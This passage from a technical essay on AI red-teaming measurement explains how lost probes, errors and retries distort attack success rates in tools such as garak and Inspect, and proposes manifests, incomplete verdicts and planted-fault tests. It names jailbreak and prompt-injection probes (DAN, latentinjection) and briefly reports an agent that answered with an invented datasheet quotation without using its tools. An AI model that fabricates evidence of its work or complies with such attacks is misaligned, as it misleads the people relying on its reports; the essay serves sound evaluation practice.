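Of these statistics, the minimum shows the weakness most clearly in a complete run, but it also changes most when the low-scoring tenth probe is missing. The median stays the same, but only because that probe's score didn't affect it in the complete run either. Losing a probe can raise the minimum but never lower it, so any error makes the model look better. With one probe missing, the true minimum could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

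Strands Agents combines results in a similar way. Its report has a row for each test case, with a column for each attack strategy's score and a last column for the worst score. In one case in the sample report, the target resisted the first strategy and the second ended in an error. The overall result for that case is "ok", based on the first strategy alone. The table marks the error with an exclamation mark, but a script that copied only the last column would lose it.

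garak can also reduce an entire scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the calculation begins with two grades from 1 to 5 for each probe-detector pair, one for its pass rate and one for its score relative to other models, and keeps the lower. garak then takes the harmonic mean, a type of average that low values pull down strongly, within tier 1 and within tier 2. The final score gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2.

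Suppose the ten probes are all in tier 1, nine graded 4 and one graded 1, and the tier 2 average is 4. The tier 1 average is 10 ÷ (9 × ¼ + 1), or about 3.1, and the final score is 3.4. Without the probe graded 1, both averages and the final score are 4. The documentation warns that relying on this number instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions". garak also prints a checksum with the score, and scores from runs with different checksums aren't comparable. The documentation doesn't explain whether a crashed probe would change the checksum.

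When probes lose only some of their results, evaluators must decide how much weight to give each probe. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) uses 44 datasets to compare models that detect malicious prompts. It gives each dataset in a group equal weight, even if a model returned usable verdicts for only 1,288 of a dataset's 1,709 rows. It leaves out datasets that have no score.

Weighting the probes equally has an advantage when attempts within a probe are lost at random. If the tenth probe lost 90 of its attempts and the remaining 10 contained 4 hits, the pooled rate would be 22 ÷ 910, or 2.4%, while the average of the ten probes' rates would still be 5.8%. But one more or one fewer hit among those 10 attempts would move the average by one percentage point. If the tenth probe lost all its attempts, both methods would give 2.0%.

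### Zero hits and the rule of three

A team that finds no successful attacks can't conclude that the attack success rate is zero. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't help, because it fails when the event never occurs, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The formula calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives a margin of zero.

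If n independent attempts produce no hits, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate at about 3 ÷ n. When each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30.

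If all 300 planned attempts are scored and none succeeds, the upper bound on the true attack success rate is 1%. If only 60 are scored and none succeeds, the upper bound is 5%. The observed success rate is 0% in both cases, so readers can't see this fivefold difference unless the report includes the number of scored attempts.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Independence is doubtful with garak's default of five responses per prompt, because a target that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Sixty attempts may cover only 12 prompts. In the extreme case where all five responses to a prompt have the same outcome, the effective sample is 12 and the exact upper bound is about 22%. In that case, even the complete run of 300 attempts, which covers 60 prompts, would have a bound of about 5%.

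The rule also assumes that the detector misses nothing and that the scored attempts represent the attacks the team's claim covers. If an outage removed 240 attempts at random, the 5% bound is reasonable. If the 240 were all the jailbreaks in the plan and the remaining 60 were encoding attacks, the bound applies only to encoding attacks. In the worst case, all 240 jailbreaks would have succeeded, and the hit rate for the whole plan would be 240 ÷ 300, or 80%.

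Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against another misuse, treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. After no hits in 300 attempts, the next 300 could still contain more than three. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that would be about 35%.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

The garak scanner adds a 95% confidence interval to the attack success rate of each probe-detector pair with at least 30 scored outputs, according to its reporting guide. It calculates the interval from bootstrap samples, 10,000 by default, drawn only from the scored outputs. A probe with 100 planned attempts but only 25 scored outputs has a rate but no interval, which may alert a reader who knows about the minimum.

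If the team used the same method on the 900 scored attempts in the ten-probe example, it would get an interval of roughly 1% to 3%. The full rate of 5.8% is well above that range because the method can only resample existing results, and none of them came from the tenth probe. The interval is a fair estimate of how much the rate might vary if the team repeated the same nine probes.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that researchers should define in advance, including which attacks it covers. They distinguish sampling variation from bias and systematic mismeasurement, and confidence intervals address only the first. In their terms, a team that loses the tenth probe has a good estimate of the success rate for the remaining probes, not for the full set it meant to test.

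Running more attempts on the nine remaining probes wouldn't solve this problem. If each made 1,000 attempts with the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 1.7% to 2.3%, which would look more precise but still exclude the rate for all ten probes. The worst-case bounds would stay at 1.8% and 11.8%, because a tenth of the plan would still be missing.

The team can allow for both kinds of uncertainty by calculating two confidence intervals, one that counts all the missing attempts as safe and one that counts them all as hits. It then takes the lower end of the first and the upper end of the second. For the original 1,000 attempts, the combined range is roughly 1% to 14%.

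## Stop, warn or log when a test cannot run

Worst-case bounds are useful only to someone who knows that tests are missing. Whether anyone finds out depends on what the tool does when it can't run a planned test.

A program can report a problem through its exit status, a number it returns to whatever started it. Zero means success and any other number means failure. People at a terminal rarely look at it, but automated pipelines use it to determine whether to go on to the next step, such as releasing a product.

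| Response to a test that can't run | Who finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The operator or the pipeline | Before the first prompt |
| Stop at the first error | The operator or the pipeline | At the first lost test |
| Stop when errors pass a set tolerance | The operator or the pipeline, if errors pass it | Later in the run |
| Finish, then return a failing exit status | The pipeline, then whoever investigates | At the end of the run |
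| Warn on screen | Anyone watching the screen | As the problem occurs |
| Write to a log only | Anyone who opens the log | Possibly never |

A tool can stop before running any tests if it detects a problem such as a misspelt name or a missing package, but it can't detect in advance an outage that happens halfway through. If it finishes the run and then reports failure, it keeps the results of the other tests and still blocks the pipeline. By default, eval-harness, a small evaluation tool, runs the rest of the suite after a timeout and then exits with a non-zero status. Users can also choose a strict mode that stops at the first error.

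### Inspect's tolerance for errors

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, lets users choose among several of these responses. It calls each test item a sample. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the `fail_on_error` setting determines how many samples can end in an error before the whole evaluation fails:

| `fail_on_error` | When the evaluation fails |
|---|---|
| True (the default) | At the first sample error |
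| False | Never because of sample errors |
| 0.1 | When more than 10% of samples have errors |
| 5 | When more than five samples have errors |

Suppose a team runs the ten-probe suite from the previous section as one Inspect evaluation of 1,000 samples, with a tolerance of 0.1. An outage makes all 100 prompt-injection samples fail. This is exactly 10% of the samples, which does not exceed the tolerance, so the evaluation succeeds and reports an attack success rate of 2.0% instead of 5.8%. Inspect shows a warning in both the terminal and its log viewer, but a script that checks only whether the evaluation succeeded would miss them.

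The tolerance applies to the whole evaluation, so Inspect treats 100 scattered errors the same as the loss of an entire probe. If the team made each probe a separate evaluation with the same tolerance, the prompt-injection evaluation would fail at its 11th error. With `--continue-on-fail`, Inspect would run the remaining samples before failing the evaluation.

Users can also have Inspect retry a sample before counting it as an error. UK AISI warns that retries can distort results, because inputs that trigger a fault get more chances to succeed. In red-teaming, this could make the target look safer than it is. Suppose a target complies with half of a probe's attacks, but every harmful reply exceeds the time limit and causes an error. Without retries, half the samples end in errors, and the evaluation fails because it exceeds its 10% tolerance. With three retries, a sample ends in an error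 only if the target complies four times in a row, which happens in about 6% of cases if the tries are independent. The other samples all end in refusals, so the evaluation succeeds with an attack success rate of 0%. Inspect records the original errors with each retried sample, and UK AISI advises users to check whether those samples have different results from the rest.

Each Inspect log has a status: "success", "error", "cancelled" or "started". A log marked "error" keeps the samples that finished before the evaluation stopped. If a log is still marked "started" when the evaluation is no longer running, the process died, for example because the machine ran out of memory. UK AISI's *Log Files* advises users to check the status before analysing any results. One of Inspect's functions for reading samples raises an error if the log is incomplete, unless the user turns this check off. Since October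 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*, truncated logs that read as empty also raise an error.

A status of "success" in Inspect doesn't mean that every sample has a score, because some samples may have errors within the tolerance. If Inspect can't read a judge model's verdict, UK AISI classes the sample as unscored, not as an error, so it apparently doesn't count towards the tolerance. If this happened on every sample, the evaluation could be marked successful with no scores. After a crash, an operator can also tell Inspect to write off the unfinished samples as errors, and the recovered log can get the status "success" if none of the expected samples is missing entirely. An optional limit prevents this when too many samples are unfinished, as they would be after a provider's outage. Readers therefore need the numbers of scored, unscored and failed samples as well as the status.

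Inspect can also treat a refusal as an error, though it doesn't by default. This would be a poor setting for the target in a red-team test, since with the default error tolerance the first refusal stops the evaluation. It makes more sense for the judge, and each model can have its own setting, so a team could turn it on only for the judge. That might have exposed the two safety items that the judge refused to score in the Manacá tests.

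UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* describes a command that runs several evaluations together and, for unattended use, returns an exit status showing whether they succeeded. UK AISI's *inspect eval* covers running evaluations without the set's bookkeeping. It lists the same error settings but doesn't define an exit status, so a pipeline that uses this command should check the status in the log.

### The case for hard failure

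A hard failure means stopping the run, or withholding the verdict, when a planned test can't run. The main argument for it is that an unattended pipeline acts only on the exit status, and people have little reason to read the log of a run that passed.

For about two weeks, the release pipeline described in *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) mishandled tests that could not run. Its final check, or gate, tested software that detects certain conditions in stored sensor readings. One run passed in 48 seconds after completing neither of its two false-positive checks and only six of its eight consistency checks. A database had not been set up, so every check that needed it failed. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced results, found none and approved the build. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time, which looked like good news. An attack success rate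 that leaves out failed requests has the same weakness, although this gate did not test an AI model.

On-screen warnings can go unnoticed even when a person is at the keyboard. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) is a developer's account of a script that scanned code changes for passwords and confidential terms before Git, a version-control program, saved them. The script got its list of forbidden patterns from a helper program, which needed a Python package. When the package was missing, the helper returned nothing, the script treated this as an empty list, and the change went through with an exit status of zero. The script had printed a message that it couldn't run, but nobody noticed. The developer's computer had three installations of Python, and the usual one had the package, so the script seemed to work in most sessions.

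Ordinary software testing has long treated an empty run as a problem. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, the widely used Python testing tool returns 0 if all the tests it collected pass and 5 if it collected none. A misconfigured pipeline that finds no tests will therefore stop. But code 5 doesn't protect against partial loss, because pytest still returns 0 if it collects only 14 of 20 planned tests and all 14 pass. A newer code, 6, means that the run exceeded a limit on warnings, so a team can use it to make a run fail over warnings that nobody was reading.

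The payment-card industry has a stricter rule for security scans. Tenable's Nessus scanner checks whether ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic, become closed or filtered during a scan, which can happen when a firewall blocks the scanner. If they do, Tenable's *PCI DSS Compliance : Scan Interference* (2018) states that the report is "insufficient to certify this server". Detectify's scanner gives a result of "Fail / Non-Compliant" if it detects a security system interfering, even if it has found no vulnerability, according to the company's *Scan Results & Compliance*. Detectify attributes this to the industry's standards council, which requires scanners to have unimpeded access.

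The payment card industry requires evidence about the system behind a firewall, even though the firewall might stop a real attacker as well as a test. An AI company that makes a claim about how a model behaves without its content filter should probably meet the same standard.

### The case against stopping

Stopping at the first error is impractical for long runs without retries. If each of 1,000 attempts has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the run has a 37% chance of finishing. One retry per attempt raises that to 99.9%. During an outage, errors are not independent, so retries are less likely to help and stopping is more reasonable.

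According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect retries automatically up to ten times by default and reuses the samples that have already finished, so restarting doesn't repeat all the work. A strict policy therefore takes much less time and compute, provided that the error is temporary. If a probe has a bug, the team still has to fix the probe or remove it from the plan.

Stopping early can also hide other problems. An audit in *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, found a pipeline that ran its tests before its type checker, which looks for certain coding errors without running the code. A failed test ended the job, so the type checker had never run and existing errors went undetected. Similarly, if a red-team run stopped when the second of ten probes crashed, the other eight would not run.

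NVIDIA's *Error Handling* describes a tool that loads training data for AI models. By default, the tool logs most errors, skips the affected samples and stops only after more than 100 errors in a row. This is sensible for a huge training set, where losing a few examples probably makes little difference. It would be a poor default for the ten-probe suite, where 100 consecutive errors could remove the most revealing probe without stopping the run.

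Users may also disable a check that keeps getting in their way. A team that needs a result by the evening may switch on an option such as garak's `--skip_unknown` and leave it on permanently. Evidence from software development suggests that people tolerate failing checks. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites research in which about 12% of builds had actively ignored failures. The audit in *Bounded Loops* found a test that failed on every run because of its own faulty design, and nobody read the reason. These findings don't show how often red teams skip tests, but they make it plausible that a team would leave a skip option on permanently.

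The commit scanner's developer argues that its false-alarm rate is therefore a security issue. During repairs, the scanner twice blocked legitimate changes because they contained definitions of the forbidden patterns. The developer added narrow, recorded exceptions instead of bypassing the scanner. Similarly, a red team testing a text-only chatbot could exclude an image-attack probe and record the reason, leaving the check in force for every other probe.

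The right response to an unknown probe name therefore depends on the purpose of the run. Someone exploring a model with an older version of garak and a configuration written for a newer one may be happy to skip the names that the older version lacks. If the run will support a safety claim, refusing to start is better, since correcting a name takes minutes and the error is found before any money is spent on prompts. Jeon's repaired gate automatically makes a similar distinction by turning strict checking on in the release pipeline and off on developers' machines.

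### Pass, fail or incomplete

A tool can avoid much of this conflict by checking separately whether the planned tests ran and whether the target was safe enough in them. It can then continue the run after an error and give a final verdict of pass, fail or incomplete.

The worst-case bounds can decide the verdict: pass if the whole range is within the team's limit, fail if the whole range is above it, and incomplete otherwise. With a limit of 5% and 1,000 planned attempts, this rule gives the following results:

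| Run | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored, 58 hits | 5.8% | 5.8% | Fail |
| Prompt-injection probe lost, 18 hits | 1.8% | 11.8% | Incomplete |
| One of the weaker probes lost, 56 hits | 5.6% | 15.6% | Fail |
| An improved target, 10 attempts lost, 20 hits | 2.0% | 3.0% | Pass |

The third run already has enough hits to fail the target, so the team can start fixing the target without repeating the lost probe. In the fourth run, too few attempts were lost to change the decision. For a claim that no attack succeeded, the limit is zero, so one missing attempt makes an otherwise clean run incomplete. A team may also want to require some scores from every probe, because a low overall rate of lost attempts can hide the loss of a small probe.

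The exit status can carry all three verdicts if the tool uses different non-zero numbers for "fail" and "incomplete". A pipeline that checks only for zero will then block both. The text-search program grep, for example, returns 0 if it finds a match, 1 if it finds none and 2 if an error occurs. The commit scanner had a second fault because its script discarded this distinction. The script used grep to remove permitted matches from its findings, and it converted every non-zero status to zero. When the pattern for permitted matches was invalid, grep printed nothing, and the script treated the empty output as meaning that no forbidden text remained.

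Jeon's repair tested the third verdict in practice. The gate now reports "unable to determine" and blocks the release if it runs fewer checks than expected. The next build ran only six of the eight consistency checks, which had previously been enough to pass, and it failed. Builds passed again only when all the checks could run. Jeon also wrote 11 regression tests for the new rule, six of which failed on the old code. The account covers a single anonymous system that outsiders can't inspect, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

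A third verdict of "incomplete" can't correct a wrong score, because the tool can only give that verdict if it correctly identifies a missing result. Jeon later learned that one of the detectors behind the gate was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped triggering, the repaired gate would not have failed. In red-teaming, the latentinjection probes scored with dan.DAN would have complete results and could pass. Red Hat's assessment would also look complete if it recorded every authentication error as a rejected prompt.

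Someone also has to set the limit on the attack success rate and any tolerance for missing tests. The team that runs the suite has the technical knowledge but may be under pressure to release the product. In Inspect, whoever writes an evaluation can set an error tolerance, and whoever runs it can override that tolerance from the command line. It would be safer for the people who will rely on the result, such as a customer or a separate safety team, to agree on both values before the run. The report should state any later change, because raising the tolerance from 5% to 10% after 8% of the tests have failed to run would accept a run that the original tolerance would have rejected.

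The verdict also depends on the list of expected tests. Jeon's gate takes its expected number of checks from the check definitions, so adding a check raises that number and deleting one lowers it. Inspect's eval sets have a similar limit. When Inspect searches a directory for evaluations, it ignores subdirectories named "tests" and files whose names begin with an underscore. An evaluation in one of those subdirectories or files would not run, and the set could still report success. To detect the omission, the tool would need a list of planned tests from another source, such as a run manifest.

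## Recording what was planned, run and scored

A run manifest begins with the plan, which the team writes before the run and stores outside the scanner. The scanner then adds what happened to each test. A usable manifest needs at least these fields:

| Field | Contents | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tests | Each probe, its detector and the expected number of attempts | Any test that is absent from the later fields |
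| Resolved names | The name the team requested and the name the tool loaded | Typos, inactive probes, renamed probes |
| Versions | The tool, its packages, its data files and any judge model | Version drift |
| Target settings | The model, its system prompt, its content filters, and the token and time limits | Tests of the wrong target, or of a filter instead of a model |
| Counts | Attempts sent, answered and scored, for each probe-detector pair | Failed requests, missing detectors |
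| Losses | The number of attempts lost, with a reason for each | Gaps that the team should repair or disclose |
| Completion marker | A last entry with the time and the way the run ended | Crashes |

The expected number of attempts has to come from the plan, because a probe that never loads can't supply it. Attacks that adapt to the target and stop once they succeed make an unpredictable number of attempts, so for these the plan should state the number of objectives instead.

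garak already works out the resolved names. Besides the selected, rejected and inactive probes, the Resolution object in garak lists the intents in the request and has a flag for whether the user chose them or garak supplied the default Safety branch. A team could copy the whole object into its manifest. A reader would then know whether the team had decided to test only the Safety intents or had never thought about the others.

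Strands Agents is a good example of how to record why a test was lost. Each errored attack in its results includes either the error message or a note that the attacking model refused its role. Engineers need that text to repair the fault, but a manifest also needs a short fixed code for each reason so that software can add up the losses. One code should mean "not applicable", because some of garak's judges skip the early turns of a conversation by design, and those turns shouldn't count as lost tests.

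### A filled-in example

The chatbot team planned 20 probes of 100 attempts each and got scores from 14. In addition, two of those 14 lost half their attempts to failed requests. A shortened manifest for the run might look like this:

```
plan:       chatbot-audit-3, 20 probes, 2,000 attempts
tool:       garak 0.18.0, Python 3.12
target:     support-bot build 412, content filter on
limits:     150 tokens, 60 seconds per request
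seed:       7

requested:  lmrc.SlurUseage
loaded:     none
attempts:   100 planned, 0 sent, 0 answered, 0 scored
lost:       100 unknown_name

requested:  goodside.Tag
loaded:     goodside.Tag
detector:   base.TriggerListDetector
attempts:   100 planned, 100 sent, 50 answered, 50 scored
lost:       50 request_timeout

(18 more probes)

totals:     2,000 planned, 1,600 sent, 1,500 answered, 1,300 scored
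ended:      run_time_limit, 2026-11-20 16:42 UTC
```

The last line shows that the run stopped normally at its time limit. A crashed run would have no such line.

The losses for all 20 probes add up as follows:

| Stage | Attempts left | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 2,000 | |
| Selected | 1,800 | 100 unknown name, 100 inactive probe |
| Sent | 1,600 | 100 missing package, 100 run time limit |
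| Answered | 1,500 | 100 request timeout |
| Scored | 1,300 | 100 missing detector, 100 empty response |

The main check is that planned attempts equal scored attempts plus recorded losses. Here, 1,300 scored attempts and 700 recorded losses add up to the 2,000 planned, so every attempt is accounted for. If the harness had failed to record the missing detector, recorded losses would total only 600, leaving 100 attempts unaccounted for. A tool that can return "incomplete" should do so in that case.

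The tool has to record each loss when it happens. If it calculates losses afterwards by subtracting scored attempts from planned ones, the scored and lost attempts will always add up to the planned total, so checking the sum cannot reveal an error.

The check should also run separately for each probe. If a retry runs one probe twice and another probe never starts, the 100 extra attempts cancel out the 100 missing ones and the totals look right.

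Two more comparisons check the published result against the manifest. Hits plus passes should equal the number of scored attempts, and the attack success rate should use that number as its denominator. The list of scored probes should also match the list in the final report. The chatbot team's lists don't match because the dashboard dropped one of the 14 probes.

Small mismatches of this kind are easy to create. Strands Agents can group results by attack strategy, with a count of attacks, a count of errors and a pass rate that excludes errors for each group. Its sample code prints the pass rate beside the count of attacks. If that count includes attacks that ended in an error, as the separate error count suggests, a strategy with two successful defences and one crash would appear as "100% defended (3 attacks)".

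### What garak's files contain

NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* includes a report from a two-probe NeMo Auditor scan in November 2025. Its configuration section contains a large part of a manifest: the garak version (0.13.2), the model, the start time, the number of responses per prompt, the date of the calibration data and the 23 models that data is based on. It also shows that nobody set a random seed. The report's header, however, identifies the target only as a full stop, so a reader has to search the configuration section for the model's name.

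The counts are available too, but a script can easily get them wrong. According to NVIDIA's project page, garak writes one log entry when the responses to a prompt arrive and another after evaluation. Each entry holds all the responses to its prompt, usually five. A fully scored probe with 20 prompts and five responses per prompt therefore leaves 40 entries for 100 responses. To count correctly, a script has to group the entries by identifier, keep the latest one in each group and count the responses inside it.

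A team can then compare those responses with the result entry for each probe-detector pair, where the number of scored outputs plus the number of "nones" should equal the number of responses. The comparison works only pair by pair because garak's table of techniques and intents pools its counts across detectors, so two detectors that check the same 100 responses add 200 to the table. A team that automates the comparison should also record which garak version its script was written for, since report formats may change between versions, according to garak's reference for its analysis tools.

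The main thing missing from these files is the plan. garak records the probe specification, but that shows only what the operator requested. If the operator left out a planned probe, the specification and the results will still match, so the files won't show the omission.

A merged report can lose even the record of which probes were requested. NeMo Auditor's sample combines two logs, one per probe. Until a fix in November 2025, garak's merging tool combined the probe specifications incorrectly, and the project's own tests had one of the errors as their expected output. The fixed tool builds the combined specification from the logs it merges. If one probe's job crashed and left no log, that probe would presumably be missing from both the specification and the results, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss.

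A missing file is ambiguous as well. NeMo Auditor creates a hit log only if the scan found a vulnerability, and a paused job has results only from the probes that finished. Someone who receives a folder without a hit log therefore can't tell whether the target resisted all the planned probes or only those that finished before the job was paused.

### Two garak issues from June 2024

garak's developers had noticed some of these gaps by 2024. On June 6 of that year Derczynski, whose personal account then hosted the project, opened two issues about them in garak's tracker. Issue 725, which has the label "bug", concerned the HTML report. If a module scored 100%, the report left out its probes. A reader couldn't tell a module that the target had passed from a module that had never run.

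garak now has a setting for this, `show_100_pass_modules`, which determines whether the HTML report gives details of entries that score 100%. According to garak's configuration guide it is on by default, and users can change it only in a configuration file, not on the command line. The NeMo Auditor sample confirms that it works, since both probes scored 100% and both appear in the report. The old ambiguity returns if someone turns the setting off, for example in a site file meant to keep reports short. The configuration section of the report does list the setting, so a careful reader can check.

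Issue 726 was a request for a "done" entry at the end of garak's run log. Without one, the log of a run that crashed after 12 probes could look like the log of a completed 12-probe run. garak already showed the end of a run on the operator's screen. In a 2023 example, it printed "report closed" and then the total running time, but someone who received only the log file would not see these messages.

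garak has apparently added the entry since. ai-blackteam's *garak export*, the documentation of another red-teaming tool that can write its results in garak's format, describes five types of record, the last of which is a "completion" entry. garak's own reporting guide doesn't mention it. A script that relies on the entry should therefore test for it by interrupting a scan on purpose.

A completion entry shows only that the harness reached the end of its list, which it also does after skipping a misspelt probe. In a file from ai-blackteam's exporter, the entry presumably shows only that the export finished, because the exporter generates all five types of record itself.

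A week before these two issues, Derczynski had opened issue 713, which proposed a test to find plugin classes that garak's enumeration misses. A probe missed this way would exist in the source code but not in the registry, so garak could reject a correctly spelled request for it as unknown.

### Vulnerable targets and planted faults

The counts in a manifest can add up even when some of the recorded results are wrong, for example if a tool records every authentication error as a refusal. Teams can look for such faults by running tests whose correct result they already know.

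One way to check a scan's setup is to run it on a target that is vulnerable on purpose. garak can test a web service or a Python function, so the target can be a short program with a stored bad reply for each probe. It would return the planted sentence about the Eiffel Tower for a latentinjection probe, the words "DAN Mode enabled" for a DAN jailbreak, and a string in the form of a product key for grandma.Win10. Every probe-detector pair should then have an attack success rate of 100% on the full number of attempts. A missing row points to a problem with selection or loading. A low rate suggests that the detector can't recognise the failure. For example, the test would reveal the pairing of latentinjection with dan.DAN, which would score 0% although its counts balance.

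garak comes with some simple test targets. One, `test.Repeat`, returns each prompt unchanged. It should break many latentinjection probes, because the sentence that the detector searches for is already in the prompt. It probably won't break an encoding probe, whose prompt contains the text only in disguise. garak also has a setting, on by default, that removes the prompt from the start of an output, so the team should make sure that this doesn't erase the echo before the detector sees it.

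Another, `test.Blank`, returns an empty reply. NVIDIA recommends pairing it with the `always.Pass` detector to try out new probes. This pairing can show that a probe loads and produces prompts, but not that a successful attack would be counted, because `always.Pass` approves any reply. According to an older copy of garak's project page, `test.Blank` fails tests that require an output.

Detectors need a similar check with stored responses. NVIDIA suggests running a new detector with a blank target and a blank probe, which gives it nothing bad to find, so a broken detector that never reports a hit could pass. A better set contains several bad replies that the detector should flag, some harmless ones that it should pass, an empty string and a missing output. The harmless replies matter because always.Fail would flag every bad reply. For a judge that runs on a hosted model, the team should repeat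 the check before each important run, since the provider may have changed the model.

A vulnerable target and stored responses both test the normal route from prompt to score. To test the accounting, a team has to break something deliberately:

| Planted fault | Correct entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Misspell the name of one probe | All its attempts lost, unknown name |
| Remove a package that one probe needs | All its attempts lost, missing package |
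| Give the scanner an expired key | No attempts answered, authentication error |
| Make the target return nothing to every tenth prompt | 10% of attempts unscored, empty response |
| Kill the process halfway through | No completion marker |

If the test with an expired key reports an attack success rate of 0% and marks every attempt as scored, the tool is counting failed requests as unsuccessful attacks. The test lets the team find this error before a key expires during a real evaluation.

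Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, ran a planted-fault experiment on a different kind of system. They work at the chipmaker Infineon, where an AI agent extracts figures such as operating temperatures from the datasheets of electronic components. Their usual test compared the agent's figure with the datasheet. Alibaba's Qwen model passed this test without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to force well-formed answers had disabled the agent's tools, and the model supplied the right figure along with an invented quotation. Someone discovered this by reading a log of the agent's tool calls.

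Ye and Lin then wrote two rules based on the agent's log, not its answer. The first flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The second flags a run in which it navigated but never used the search or table tools that would let it check its answer. To test the rules, they took 25 claims from datasheets and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each, once without the navigation tools and once without the checking tools. They set the final answer in every run to one known to be correct. The old test flagged none of the 50 runs, and the rules flagged all 50. In similar experiments, the rules caught 32 of 32 faults with GPT-5.1 and 21 of 21 with Qwen. These totals are smaller partly because many of the sabotaged runs stopped with an error and so weren't silent failures.

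Each planted fault removed exactly the tools whose use the rules check, so the perfect recall is, as Ye and Lin state, "by construction". The experiment confirms that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't measure how many other silent failures they would catch.

The false-alarm result is better evidence. The rules flagged none of 207 normal runs, but many of these runs repeated the same claim with the same model, so Ye and Lin don't treat them as independent trials. The upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate is 4.0% if each of the 74 combinations of claim and model counts as one trial, and about 11% if each of the 25 claims does.

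Ye and Lin also tested a fault that the rules were not designed for. In 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools appeared to work but returned either nothing or pages from the wrong datasheet. The agent usually declined to answer. In eight runs it answered, and all eight answers were wrong. Six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. The agent had made every call the rules require, so the rules could not flag these runs.

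The same limit applies to a red team that tests its own manifest. An engineer who writes a code for timeouts and then causes a timeout will see the code appear. The test would be more informative if a colleague who had not read the accounting code chose the faults. One good fault to include is a target that answers every prompt with an error page but reports success to the scanner. Each attempt would then count as answered, and most detectors would score the error page as a safe reply.

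Ye and Lin recommend using their warnings to send a run to a person for review, not to block a release automatically. That is reasonable for rules that infer a problem from an agent's behaviour. But a manifest with 100 attempts unaccounted for needs less interpretation, so stopping the release until someone finds them seems justified.

### Complete runs of incomplete test sets

Once the counts balance and the planted faults appear where they should, a team can be fairly confident that its planned tests ran, but the plan may still have omitted the attacks that matter most. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much existing test sets leave out.

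One study tested AI agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. In one case, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a particular email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the payment link from a different, possibly malicious one. The harm in these tests comes from how the agent handles an ambiguous or complicated task, not from a user attacking it. The work is therefore closer to general safety testing than to red-teaming, although a red team could use a similar method.

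The method, which they call SafeAudit, has three steps:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and ways in which each could go wrong. It then turns these into 500 test cases for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
2. A language model reads the cases in an existing test set and writes a safety rule for each, in the form "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce these to a short list that still prevents all the failures in the existing set.
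3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and remove each new case that a judge model now considers safe.

The cases that are still unsafe at the end are failures that no one would have learned to prevent from the existing test set. Their share of the 500 is the "uncovered rate", which was 56.4% (282 cases) for an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

Chen and colleagues audited three test sets in four environments each. Averaging their results over the four environments gives these uncovered rates:

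| Test set | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. According to the paper's summary, existing test sets leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The average of all 36 results is 31%, but every average for AgentHarm is below 20%. An adapted version of an earlier method, SIRAJ, found a higher uncovered rate than SafeAudit in five of the 36 comparisons.

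The percentages are harder to interpret than the summary suggests, because they are shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated, and a different generator would produce different cases. They can't be shares of all possible unsafe behaviour, which Chen and colleagues describe as unbounded.

The rate also depends on the agent. In Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, it was 45% for Qwen3-32B but 9.8% for GPT-5 on the same test set. GPT-5 is evidently better at applying a rule to a situation that the rule's author didn't foresee. Changing the judge to GPT-4.1 also lowered the email rate for GPT-4o-mini from 56.4% to 45.8%, though SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than the simple baseline.

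Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that a run can complete every test and still miss a lot. A report therefore needs to describe what its test set contains and give the share of tests that ran.

### Reporting guidance and disclosure law

In its guidance on AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends that testers set minimum coverage criteria before they begin, including which layers of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many inputs. Because "coverage gaps are findings", it also recommends that they then report the threat categories they didn't test.

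Teams whose security tools display only findings can record a missing test as a finding. An entry such as "prompt injection: not tested" then appears in the same list as the successful attacks, and someone has to deal with it. This works whether the team never planned the test or planned it and lost it.

Official guidance has concentrated on benchmarks. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, the draft asks evaluators to report their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.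 A team that followed this advice would find it hard to publish a 0% result from an incomplete run without qualification, but it could still fail to mention a lost probe.

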